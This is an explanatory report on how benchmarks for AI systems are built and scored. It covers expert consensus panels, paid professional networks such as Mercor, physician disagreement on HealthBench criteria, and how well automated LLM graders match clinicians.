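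Metrics Reloaded, the framework for choosing image-analysis metrics, came out of a longer process with six stages, five workshops and nine surveys. It began with 30 experts from 25 institutions, whom the organisers chose mainly because they belonged to one of three initiatives on image analysis. A core team wrote the surveys and the other members answered them. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe the stages:

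1. **Scope.** The panel collected examples of metrics that fail, held a first workshop in December 2020, and used three more surveys to agree on terminology, a shortlist of metrics and a first version of the problem fingerprint (the structured description of a task).
2. **Drafting.** Members formed five groups. Three wrote recommendations for different types of task, one dealt with problems common to all of them, and one checked that the framework would meet the needs of clinicians and biologists.
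3. **Merging.** The core team combined the drafts into decision trees.
4. **Internal testing.** Members tried out the trees with their own teams, and the core team revised them.
5. **Public feedback.** The core team put a draft online in June 2022, and 186 researchers responded.
6. **Voting.** The panel, which had grown to 73, voted on ten components. Members could then veto the last changes to wording and layout, but nobody did.

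Public feedback led the panel to add expected cost, the metric the framework recommends when some errors are worse than others. Expected cost is well known in speech recognition, but the panel had worked for a year and a half without including it. Seven people who gave substantial feedback joined the panel.

Nine of the ten components passed in the first round of voting. The tenth, on checking whether a model's probabilities are accurate, went through two revisions. Some members wanted to drop one family of metrics for this because people wrongly take a good result to mean that the model's score is the patient's true risk. Only one member still disagreed at the end.

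The panel formally made the final decisions, but the core team strongly influenced what the panel voted on, because it wrote the questions, analysed the answers and merged the drafts. Such influence is hard to avoid. *Color-map recommendation for MR relaxometry maps* (2024), a Delphi process on how to colour medical scans, reworded questions between rounds when panellists found them ambiguous or pointed out omissions. For *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a guideline for studies of scientific publishing, the three moderators of the consensus meeting took no part in the discussion or the vote.

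Organisers also choose how much agreement counts as consensus. The colour-map panel required 75% and the GLOBAL panel 80%. An item supported by 25 of 32 people (78%) would therefore meet the colour-map threshold but not the GLOBAL one. Because the choice can change the result, organisers should set the threshold before the first round, as the colour-map organisers did.

High overall agreement can also hide a split between professions. About five of the 73 members behind Metrics Reloaded had a purely clinical background. If all five had voted against a component, disagreement would still have been only 7%, which matches the highest first-round disagreement for any of the nine components. There is no sign that this happened, but the totals can't rule it out. Reporting the votes by profession would take almost no effort and would show whether it did.

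The workshops probably also weakened the protection against dominant members, since people debated openly between surveys and just over half of the panel were professors. Time is a bigger limitation. The privacy panel took about ten months and the Metrics Reloaded panel more than a year and a half. That is fine for choosing metrics that may stay in use for decades, but benchmarks such as HealthBench date quickly. If a panel took as long to agree on criteria for individual answers, the test might be out of date by the time it finished.

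### Workshops inside a development team

Developers rarely describe how they work with experts day to day. The most detailed account is *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), an ethnography of a team at a private American university. Researchers spent 12 weeks with the team in the summer of 2025 and recorded what its members did. (Szymanski also led the experiment with dietitians and mathematics teachers.) The three developers were building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The experts came from the university's teaching centre, where they give lecturers this kind of advice in person.

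The developers needed examples of good advice, both to train the chatbot and to judge its answers. They hoped to record real consultations but gave up because recording could discourage lecturers from coming and damage their trust in the service. They then staged conversations with four participants, but this produced few transcripts, which needed heavy editing. Finally, they built a simulator in which an AI model played a lecturer with a problem and an expert typed replies. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour and working when it suited them, produced over 130 dialogues. These were still too few for training, so the team generated about 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The team ran out of time to check the synthetic dialogues and looked only at what the chatbot produced after training on them.

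The developers also drafted criteria for an automated grader from advice they found online. They realised these were generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The developers began by explaining the project and the grader. The experts then edited the draft criteria in a shared document, compared some of the chatbot's answers with the grader's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. They made the criteria more descriptive and clarified the scales, but did not change the structure much.

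The team then asked experts to score the chatbot with these criteria, so that it could check the grader against their scores. For each conversation, an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating with reasons. The experts found this so tedious that the developers took over the scoring, reasoning that they had worked with the experts closely enough to know how an expert would apply the criteria. The developers also adjusted the grader's instructions until its rankings were closer to the experts' and their own.

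This is understandable for a small team with a deadline, but it means the grader partly reproduced the developers' idea of what an expert would think. The workshops lasted four and a half hours in total, which is not long to learn a profession's standards. Developers are most likely to miss the errors that only an expert would notice, and experts were involved to catch those errors.

The developers also made the final decision about which criteria mattered. The technical lead explained that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, it might not be important, and the team would try another that separated the models better. This is sensible for comparing two models, but it can be a mistake for safety, because a criterion that every model meets today may be the one that a later version must never fail. If an expert had added "refers a student who mentions suicide to the counselling service",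 two good models would both pass, and by this reasoning the criterion would seem unimportant.

### Problems in the workshops and their remedies

Szymanski and colleagues interviewed the developers and experts about what had gone wrong and proposed remedies. The project itself tested hardly any of them.

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Tested in the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts confused judging the chatbot with judging the criteria | Teach experts how automated grading works; send the criteria in advance | Partly. Sample scores with the grader's explanations helped, but nobody tried sending the criteria in advance |
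| Experts could not see how their edits changed the scores | A tool that rescores answers while experts edit | No, though other researchers have built such tools |
| Experts tired of typing replies to the simulator | Voice input and more varied tasks | No |
| Experts worried about giving away professional knowledge | Consent forms that state each use, licences that limit reuse, and credit or shared rights | No |
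| Developers replaced experts as raters | Expert review at regular points in the project | No |

The roles were easy to confuse because the chatbot advised a lecturer, the grader scored the chatbot, and the expert had to improve the grader's criteria. One expert recalled, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing." Experts tended to think about how they would like the chatbot to behave, which is useful, but somebody still has to turn that knowledge into criteria a grader can apply. Developers could perhaps let experts criticise answers in their own words, then write the criteria together with them. Nobody has tested this approach with this team.

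The lack of live testing probably explains why the experts changed so little. When they disagreed with the grader's score, they could reword a criterion but couldn't see whether the new wording fixed the problem. This looks like the easiest of the five problems to solve, because an automated grader can quickly rescore a few answers. Live testing does risk overfitting, since experts might keep editing until the scores look right on the three or four answers in front of them. The developers should keep some answers back for a final check.

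Fatigue also affected the data. One expert worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time, managed two or three conversations, and picked the more interesting problems to stay engaged. If others did the same, the dialogues contain too few of the routine problems that lecturers bring most often.

Experts' worry about giving away their knowledge is harder to deal with. One expert spoke of handing the simulator "all my tips and tricks". The experts had agreed to take part and the approved terms covered the use of their material, but the material went from the simulator into synthetic dialogues and then into the trained model, further from its source each time. The experts accepted this partly because they trusted their own university, and would have felt less comfortable helping a company.

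A licence that limits reuse would work better for evaluation criteria than for training data. Criteria remain a document that has authors and that a developer can stop using. Once an expert's advice has been used to train a model, it is very hard to remove, so one who objects later has little leverage. Experts should therefore be asked separately for consent to evaluation and to training, even when both use the same dialogues.

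These findings come from one team at one university, and the researcher left before the chatbot went into use. The study can't show how common these problems are. But none of them depended on anything specific to teaching, and a hospital that gave doctors the same tasks would probably run into most of them.

### Paid networks of professionals

Large benchmarks need more experts than a developer can usually find among colleagues. Companies such as Mercor recruit professionals and sell their work to AI developers. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system interviews applicants to Mercor, and staff then review the interviews. Mercor told the magazine that it hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, 80% of them in the United States.

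Two benchmarks of professional work show how such recruitment continues once a project starts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, for which the company worked with outside vendors. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, Mercor's own test of work in medicine, law, consulting and investment banking.

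| | GDPval | APEX |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | At least 4 years, average 14 | Average of more than 7 years |
| Screening | CV, video interview, background check, training and quiz | Interview of 30–45 minutes, then a paid test of 1–2 hours in writing prompts and rubrics |
| Experts' main task | Turn real work into a request and a finished product | Write a prompt from daily work, find the sources, then write a rubric |
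| Quality control | At least three human reviews per task, five on average | Reviewers approve or reject the prompt, then review the rubric; Mercor drops weak performers |
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 400 hidden cases, 137 experts |

Mercor's paid test is a good idea because knowing a subject and writing a good rubric are different skills. But if Mercor selects people who already write rubrics the way its reviewers like them, it may lose an excellent doctor who thinks the format leaves out what matters.

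For its main GDPval results, OpenAI asks experts to choose the better of two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, instead of scoring them with a rubric. The researchers collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Testing one model therefore takes about 2,000 hours of professional work, which helps explain why developers want automated graders. Experts could rank several products at once, which would reduce the total.

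Paid projects differ in who has the final say. *PhysicianBench* (2026), the test in which models work with electronic health records, gives it to physicians. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, an AI agent proposed revisions, and the physicians then saw the text before and after each edit and approved or rejected it with a reason. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. The developers then adapted the tasks and rubrics and chose which criteria to keep, without another round of human review. Wang and colleagues made expert review of FinProBench's rubrics optional.

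"Experts reviewed the rubric" can therefore describe very different degrees of control. The physicians could stop a bad edit, while the office experts could only recommend changes and were not asked about the final version. PhysicianBench has only 100 tasks, however, and approving every edit to more than 30,000 criteria would take far more work. A less demanding compromise would be to show experts a random sample of the final criteria and publish how many they reject.

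### Pay and working conditions

Advertised pay can be high. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, a copy of a Mercor advertisement, lists $80–90 an hour for designing and reviewing benchmarks. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers. Patwardhan and colleagues say that OpenAI pays its GDPval experts well but don't give the amount.

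Hourly rates are a poor guide to what contractors earn. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day. Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both figures describe the same period, contractors earn an average of roughly $470 a week. Many presumably have other jobs, but a few hours of highly paid work is not a secure living for those who don't.

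*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes the experience of Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who had lost work to AI. Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Managers did not tell her the client's name or the project's purpose. She enjoyed the work, but the project stopped after two days, and a manager cancelled it without warning a few days later.

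This kind of secrecy also harms the evaluation. A doctor who doesn't know whether a nurse or a patient will read the answer can't sensibly decide how many points to deduct for a wrong dose. A developer could keep its name secret and still tell the experts who the users are.

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) adds that non-disclosure agreements cover the work. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to ask an expert why a criterion was included, or whether a reviewer removed one the expert thought essential. The article also notes that contractors' rubrics are used both to train models and to test them, so the separate consent that the InstructAI experts needed would make sense for these contractors too.

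Experts in a Delphi process usually receive credit instead. The experts behind Metrics Reloaded are named as authors, and researchers who gave public feedback could choose to be named in the acknowledgements. The papers on GDPval and APEX thank their experts only as a group. OpenAI removed information that could identify the experts from the GDPval tasks it published, which protects their privacy but leaves them unable to show which work is theirs. Letting each expert choose between credit and anonymity would be simple.

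### Selection, self-interest and funding

Every method of finding experts leaves some out. Metrics Reloaded started with people who were already active in image-analysis organisations. OpenAI looked for a record of recognition, promotion and management, which probably favours people who have done well under their profession's current standards. Mercor gave priority to people with experience of labelling data. 80% of its contractors are in the United States, so they may know more about American practice than about what a clinic in Kenya can offer.

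Some experts have close ties to the industry whose products they judge. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a video editing benchmark, accepted 20 of the roughly 50 candidates it screened. Nine of the 20 worked for video AI companies and four for AI film studios. The benchmark's developers reasonably wanted people who knew how video AI systems fail, but people who build these systems may also be more forgiving of their usual faults than an editor who has to repair the result.

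Professionals' interests could bias the criteria they write. A lawyer who fears losing work to AI has a reason to write demanding criteria, while a contractor hoping for another project has a reason to write whatever the reviewers will approve. None of these projects measured either effect. Scoring professionals' own work with the same rubric is a partial check. Physicians averaged 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, so its criteria require much more than their answers usually contained. That may suit a test meant to separate strong models, but a score of 60 on it does not mean a model fails to meet the standard of ordinary practice.

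Hiding the source of each answer also helps, but is hard to do completely. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that GDPval's graders might have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and that Grok's answers sometimes included its name.

Developers pay for much of this work and might favour their own models, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in OpenAI's GDPval. A less visible risk is that the funder chooses what to test. GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary context and allow no questions, which leaves out the part of the job where a professional works out what the client needs. This helps AI models in general, not just OpenAI's, when they are compared with professionals. The researchers acknowledge the limitation and found that models did worse with less context.

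Mercor has a different interest, because it sells expert work and benefits when benchmarks show that models still need more of it. That interest is relevant to its *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which counts 208 of 923 occupations as covered by benchmarks and presents the rest as a gap. It is no reason to disbelieve APEX, on which the best model in late 2025 scored 67.0%. The map still helps show which professions are represented in benchmarks. It counts five of seven legal occupations as covered, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and nine of 62 in education and libraries.

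When a company compares its product with freelancers, buyers should want an outsider to choose at least one of the two groups involved, the freelancers or the raters who judge the results. In *Tendem* (2026), which evaluates a service that combines AI with human workers, the company's team chose both. It hired the freelancers on Upwork, preferring the cheapest with a success rate above 80%, or a promising newcomer. The raters came from the company's own professional network, and only one judged each task, although they had to pass an exam and the team spot-checked many of their judgements.

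Public funding reduces conflicts of interest but does not remove them. Public bodies provided much of the funding for Metrics Reloaded, yet its panel members declared interests that included jobs at Siemens and Nvidia. Still, no single company chose the panel, and the declarations let readers see who might gain.

### Including the people affected

People outside a profession can also have relevant knowledge, and in some fields an evaluation should question professionals' habits. American estate agents, for example, have a history of steering, or directing buyers to different neighbourhoods according to race. A developer that asked experienced agents to define a good housing recommendation could build old patterns into the metric without anyone intending it.

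The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, has tested whether language models steer home buyers in this way. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure. An evaluation can then follow good technical practice and still miss discrimination if nobody made it part of the objective. They asked for separate results for groups that civil rights law protects, and for legal and compliance teams to help set the objectives. Those teams know the law, but they work for the organisation that wants to use the system, so they are a poor substitute for the home buyers.

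Members of the public usually can't judge whether a drug dose or a legal argument is correct, which is a good reason to leave such criteria to professionals. This limit doesn't apply to deciding how bad an error is for the person who suffers it. A patient who would lose a day's wages for an unnecessary appointment knows something about its cost that a doctor may not.

Another objection is that people may misunderstand the question, as some participants in the bowel scan experiment seem to have done. The teaching experts also misunderstood their task, and the proposed response was to explain it better and give them more time, which patients deserve too. Evaluators should treat any preference that disappears after a clear explanation, whether a patient's or an expert's, as a poor basis for a metric.

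Deciding who can speak for the people affected is harder. Advocacy groups have experience and can spend months on a technical document, but they are unelected and may care most about the harms they already campaign on. A few patients on a panel can't represent all patients. Professional panels have the same weakness, and the Metrics Reloaded panel did not represent all radiologists. For questions about values, a random sample of patients is probably better than a few representatives, and a choice experiment can collect their answers without asking them to complete nine surveys.

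Public consultation is cheaper and open to everyone, but gives participants little power. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft method for designing evaluations, and NIST decides what to do with the comments. It invited all stakeholders to respond, giving as examples organisations that run evaluations, business decision-makers, procurement specialists, researchers and technical staff. Patients, tenants and pupils could also comment, but only if they heard about the consultation and had time to read the draft.

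A hospital could go further at modest cost by asking a sample of patients how they weigh missed emergencies against needless visits, letting doctors write the medical criteria, and showing both groups the final weights before testing begins. If the two groups still disagreed, the hospital could calculate the score under each set of weights. Often the same model would score highest under both, and the disagreement would not affect the purchase. If different models scored highest, the hospital's managers would have to choose between the patients' priorities and the doctors', and should do so openly instead of leaving the choice to whoever wrote the scoring code.

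## How far experts agree and how well automated graders follow them

Once the criteria and weights are final, someone still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Suppose a reply to the parent of the baby with a fever says "call your doctor today". One physician may accept this as saying that the baby needs to see a doctor urgently. Another may object that a phone call is not a visit and that "today" could mean this evening. If physicians often disagree like this, a benchmark score depends partly on who graded the answers, and an automated grader has no single human verdict to reproduce.

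### How often HealthBench's physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas calculated the 22.5% disagreement rate for HealthBench from 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, which OpenAI collected to check its automated grader. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, a reply and one of the 34 consensus criteria.

The 22.5% figure treats a 4–1 split the same as a 3–2 split, and it tends to rise with the number of physicians who judge each case. Pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of physicians who gave different verdicts, avoids both problems:

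pairwise disagreement = 2 × (number who say "met") × (number who say "not met") / (n × (n − 1)),

where n is the number of physicians. Suppose three of five physicians accept the reply to the parent and two reject it. Five physicians form ten pairs, and six of those pairs disagree, so the result is 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.6. A 4–1 split gives 0.4. The average for HealthBench is 22%, almost the same as the simpler figure, because 94.1% of the cases had only two physicians.

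Agreement of 78% sounds high, but the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people who said "met" at random 77% of the time would also agree often. They would disagree in only 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account:

chance-corrected agreement = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.22/0.354 = 0.38.

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. HealthBench's physicians were therefore little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the two statistics researchers report most often, are versions of this calculation.

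Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare and had two physicians judge a reply to nearly all of them. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, slightly less than HealthBench's 78%, but their chance-corrected agreement was higher, at 0.51. Their verdicts were more evenly divided between "met" and "not met", so chance alone would have produced agreement only about half the time.

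Experts disagree more when they use scales with more than two points. In Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues' *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), 15 clinicians rated 250 answers, images and videos on four-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and empathy. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", pairs matched 59.3% to 79.6% of the time. Part of that rise comes from chance agreement, which is more likely with two options than with four. The rest suggests that clinicians often agree on whether an answer is acceptable but differ on how good it is, which is a reason to use yes-or-no criteria.

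### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, which means few physicians were strict or lenient in general. Removing the verdicts of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain almost nothing by screening out harsh markers.

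The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance, because replies meet some criteria more often than others. It explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement itself, so the criteria did not differ much in how much disagreement they caused. Medical specialty did not predict disagreement any better, as none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference.

This leaves 81.8% of the variance unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as noise, meaning physicians react differently to particular cases or judge inconsistently from day to day. But their model has no term for the reply, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers. If one reply recommends taking the baby to hospital and another recommends waiting a week, the verdicts on the same criterion should differ.

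The chance-corrected agreement of 0.38 gives a rough idea of how much of the 81.8% is of this kind. It means that any two physicians share about 38% of the variance. The criterion accounts for about 16 percentage points of this, and the other 22 probably come from differences between replies that both physicians recognised. That leaves about 60% of the variance as actual disagreement, which is still a lot but clearly less than 81.8%.

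The most useful finding concerns missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| True medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high in conversations with missing context or unclear wording as in conversations without uncertainty. True medical ambiguity had no detectable effect, although the confidence interval (0.82 to 1.25 times the odds) does not rule out a small one. A possible explanation is that doctors who know the evidence is unclear can still agree that a reply should say so. But if a parent asks for advice without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a toddler, and they will judge the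 same reply differently.

An evaluator could reduce this kind of disagreement by having the criterion state what a good reply does about missing facts, such as asking for the baby's age before giving advice. This would be better than adding the facts to the conversation, because real patients leave facts out. Disagreement would probably fall only modestly, since the labels in the table explain only about 3.4% of the variation in it. The comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for which criteria physicians were applying, and the criteria for incomplete conversations may be harder to judge.

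Nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement is random, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Benchmark developers could easily check this by mixing some repeated cases into a physician's workload. If physicians often contradicted themselves, more verdicts per case would help, but clearer criteria probably would not.

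### What to do with a split verdict

Suppose again that three of five physicians accept "call your doctor today". Under a majority vote, the reply meets the criterion, and the result doesn't record the two objections. In the 94.1% of HealthBench cases with only two physicians, every disagreement is a tie, so a majority vote can't settle it.

Projects with two raters therefore need another way to settle ties. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a senior expert decides, and the deepest disagreements go to a larger group that votes if it can't agree. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), pairs of Rwandan clinicians instead discussed any scores more than one point apart on a five-point scale, and the researchers dropped the 18 items on which the pairs could not agree. Discussion can correct an oversight,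 but it can also let the more confident clinician win. The researchers kept no record of how the scores changed, so readers can't tell which happened more often.

Evaluators can also keep only the cases on which every physician agreed. This consensus subset has an unambiguous answer key, but using it would remove more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases, including the reply to the parent. Most of the lost cases are borderline, since physicians tend to agree about replies that are clearly good or clearly bad. The subset is suitable for checking that a model avoids obvious failures, but a high score on it is little evidence of how the model handles harder cases.

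Reporting the spread keeps the most information. The benchmark would record that 60% of physicians accepted the reply, and readers could tell a verdict that every physician rejects from one that a large minority shares. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this approach. It requires more physicians, because two can only produce results of 0%, 50% or 100%. A developer that can't afford five physicians for every criterion could use five only for the criteria with the largest penalties.

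Finally, evaluators can try to prevent the split by basing criteria on clinical guidelines. The criterion "Says the baby needs to see a doctor urgently" could become "tells the parent to have the baby examined within the time the national guideline sets". Any physician could then check the reply against a published text. Experts also write the guidelines, so some disagreement remains, but they will usually have debated the question for longer than a physician marking a benchmark can.

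Guidelines don't cover everything, and Williams and colleagues point out that many poorer countries lack a comprehensive set. Guidelines also differ between countries and go out of date. The rubric for one HealthBench conversation from Brazil, about chest pain, required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues translated the rubric into Japanese without adapting it, none of 54 replies met that criterion, but 48 did after they changed the number to Japan's 119. Guideline-based criteria therefore need someone to maintain them, and each country needs its own version.

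### How evaluators check an automated grader

Evaluators check a grader by having it judge replies that experts have already judged, then comparing the verdicts. The simplest measure is the percentage of verdicts that match, but it can be badly misleading. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and compared five possible graders with physicians' verdicts on 6,853 HealthBench items. Where the physicians agreed with each other, they had marked 85.2% of the criteria as met, so a program that always answered "met" would be right 85.2% of the time, more often than three of the five graders.

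Most of the medical benchmarks use macro F1 to avoid this problem. For the verdict "met",

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician mark as met. FP counts those that only the grader marks as met, and FN those that only the physician does. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", which is calculated the same way. The program that always prints "met" has an F1 of 0.92 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.46.

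The last column of this table follows from the others.

| Grader | Overall agreement | Met criteria marked as met | Unmet criteria marked as unmet | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.68 |
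| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

Macro F1 identifies the useless program, but choosing a grader still requires weighing missed cases against false alarms, as choosing a metric for a cancer test does. The two graders with the highest macro F1 marked as met about half of the criteria that physicians considered unmet. GPT-5 had the lowest macro F1 of the five but detected 82% of the unmet criteria. A hospital looking for dangerous replies for doctors to review might prefer GPT-5 and accept the false alarms, while a developer comparing average scores might not. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its overall share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians' and because anyone can run it on their own hardware.

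HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was 0.709, while physicians scored against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeats the check with Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, and reports 0.698 for the model and 0.672 for the physicians.

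HealthBench scores from different graders are hard to compare, even when the graders have nearly the same macro F1. Gemma-4-31B gave gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported on the full HealthBench and 11.6 more on HealthBench Hard, but 6.4 fewer on HealthBench Consensus. Differences in how the researchers ran the model may explain some of these gaps. Rankings are usually more stable than scores. When *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, was scored with a different grader, the same model stayed in first place, but one of the other two models in the top three changed.

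### Graders that seem to beat the doctors

Hisada and colleagues tested nine current graders on their Japanese benchmark and found F1 scores from 0.795 to 0.851. The physicians scored 0.756 against each other, so all nine graders seem to have scored higher than they did.

This comparison is unfair to the physicians. The researchers measured the graders against the final verdicts, which a group had reviewed to resolve disagreements, but measured the physicians against each other. If each physician gave the final verdict 86% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two physicians would both be right in 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of cases and both wrong in another 2%, so they would agree in 76%. The Japanese physicians agreed almost exactly that often, so each of them may have been as close to the final verdicts as the best grader was.

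*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a better comparison, which puts physicians and the automated grader in more similar positions. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics independently judged 159 replies. The researchers then compared each physician's judgments with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreements between those two.

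The benchmark's passing rule is less convincing. A grader passes if its macro F1 is no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. Confidence intervals get wider as samples get smaller, so a mediocre grader could meet the second condition more easily if researchers tested it on fewer replies. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a preset minimum would instead make it easier to pass with a larger sample.

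The most capable model is not necessarily the best grader. In the Japanese test, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small downloadable model, scored highest and GPT-6.1-Sol scored lowest. The top four were too close to separate, but the gap between first and last was clear enough to matter. Even the best grader changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it marked the same replies twice against the same criteria. Across a thousand criteria, most of these changes should cancel out, but a doctor investigating one surprising result should run the grader several times.

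### What graders miss

Automated graders tend to match experts less well when the experts judge an answer's overall quality. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two AI answers to 25 requests in their own field. GPT-4, acting as a grader, and ten members of the public for each field chose between the same pairs of answers.

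| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, when told to act as one | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with the public | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the grader was closer to chance than to perfect agreement with the experts. Telling it to act as an expert hardly helped. With 25 requests, a gain of four points could come from a single changed choice.

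The written explanations show why the grader sided with the public. It often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could follow. It also tended not to flag harmful advice. One psychologist, for example, strongly objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that developers trained the model mostly on ordinary users' preferences. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

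The Rwandan study is more recent and larger, though its models date from 2025. Community health workers submitted questions, which five AI models and local clinicians answered. Six other Rwandan clinicians scored about 3,000 of the answers from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, and five automated graders scored the same answers. Williams and colleagues counted a grader as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

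Claude Opus 4.1 did best and was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. The researchers then combined the graders into juries so that harsh and lenient ones would offset each other. The best jury was equivalent on five criteria, only one more than Claude alone, even though the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores.

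Every grader failed on demographic bias, which covers unfair treatment by age, gender, race, ethnicity or income. The graders gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found bias in some of them. The clinicians may sometimes have been wrong, but a grader that gives everything full marks can't distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones, and a developer who relied on it would report that the system was free of bias. Using a jury of five graders doesn't fix this, because the average is still perfect when all five scores are.

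*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies that used automated graders. In 36 of them, the researchers did not test the grader for any kind of bias, and only one study tested for demographic bias.

Claude and Gemini also favoured longer answers, even though the researchers had told the graders to ignore length. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, compared with 1.20 for both GPT-5 and the clinicians. The clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly than any automated grader favoured answers from its own model family, perhaps partly because local clinicians' answers suited local practice better.

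Three of the five graders also gave scores clearly further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English. A developer that checks its grader only in English therefore can't assume the result holds for other languages.

Equivalence on four criteria also doesn't show that the automated graders and clinicians agree on individual answers, because two markers can have the same average while giving high scores to different answers. Chance-corrected agreement on individual answers averaged 0.22 between graders and clinicians, compared with 0.32 between clinicians and 0.53 between graders. Because the graders agreed more with each other than with the clinicians, agreement among several models is poor evidence that they are right. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same problem when a grader and the model it judges come from the same family and share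 blind spots.

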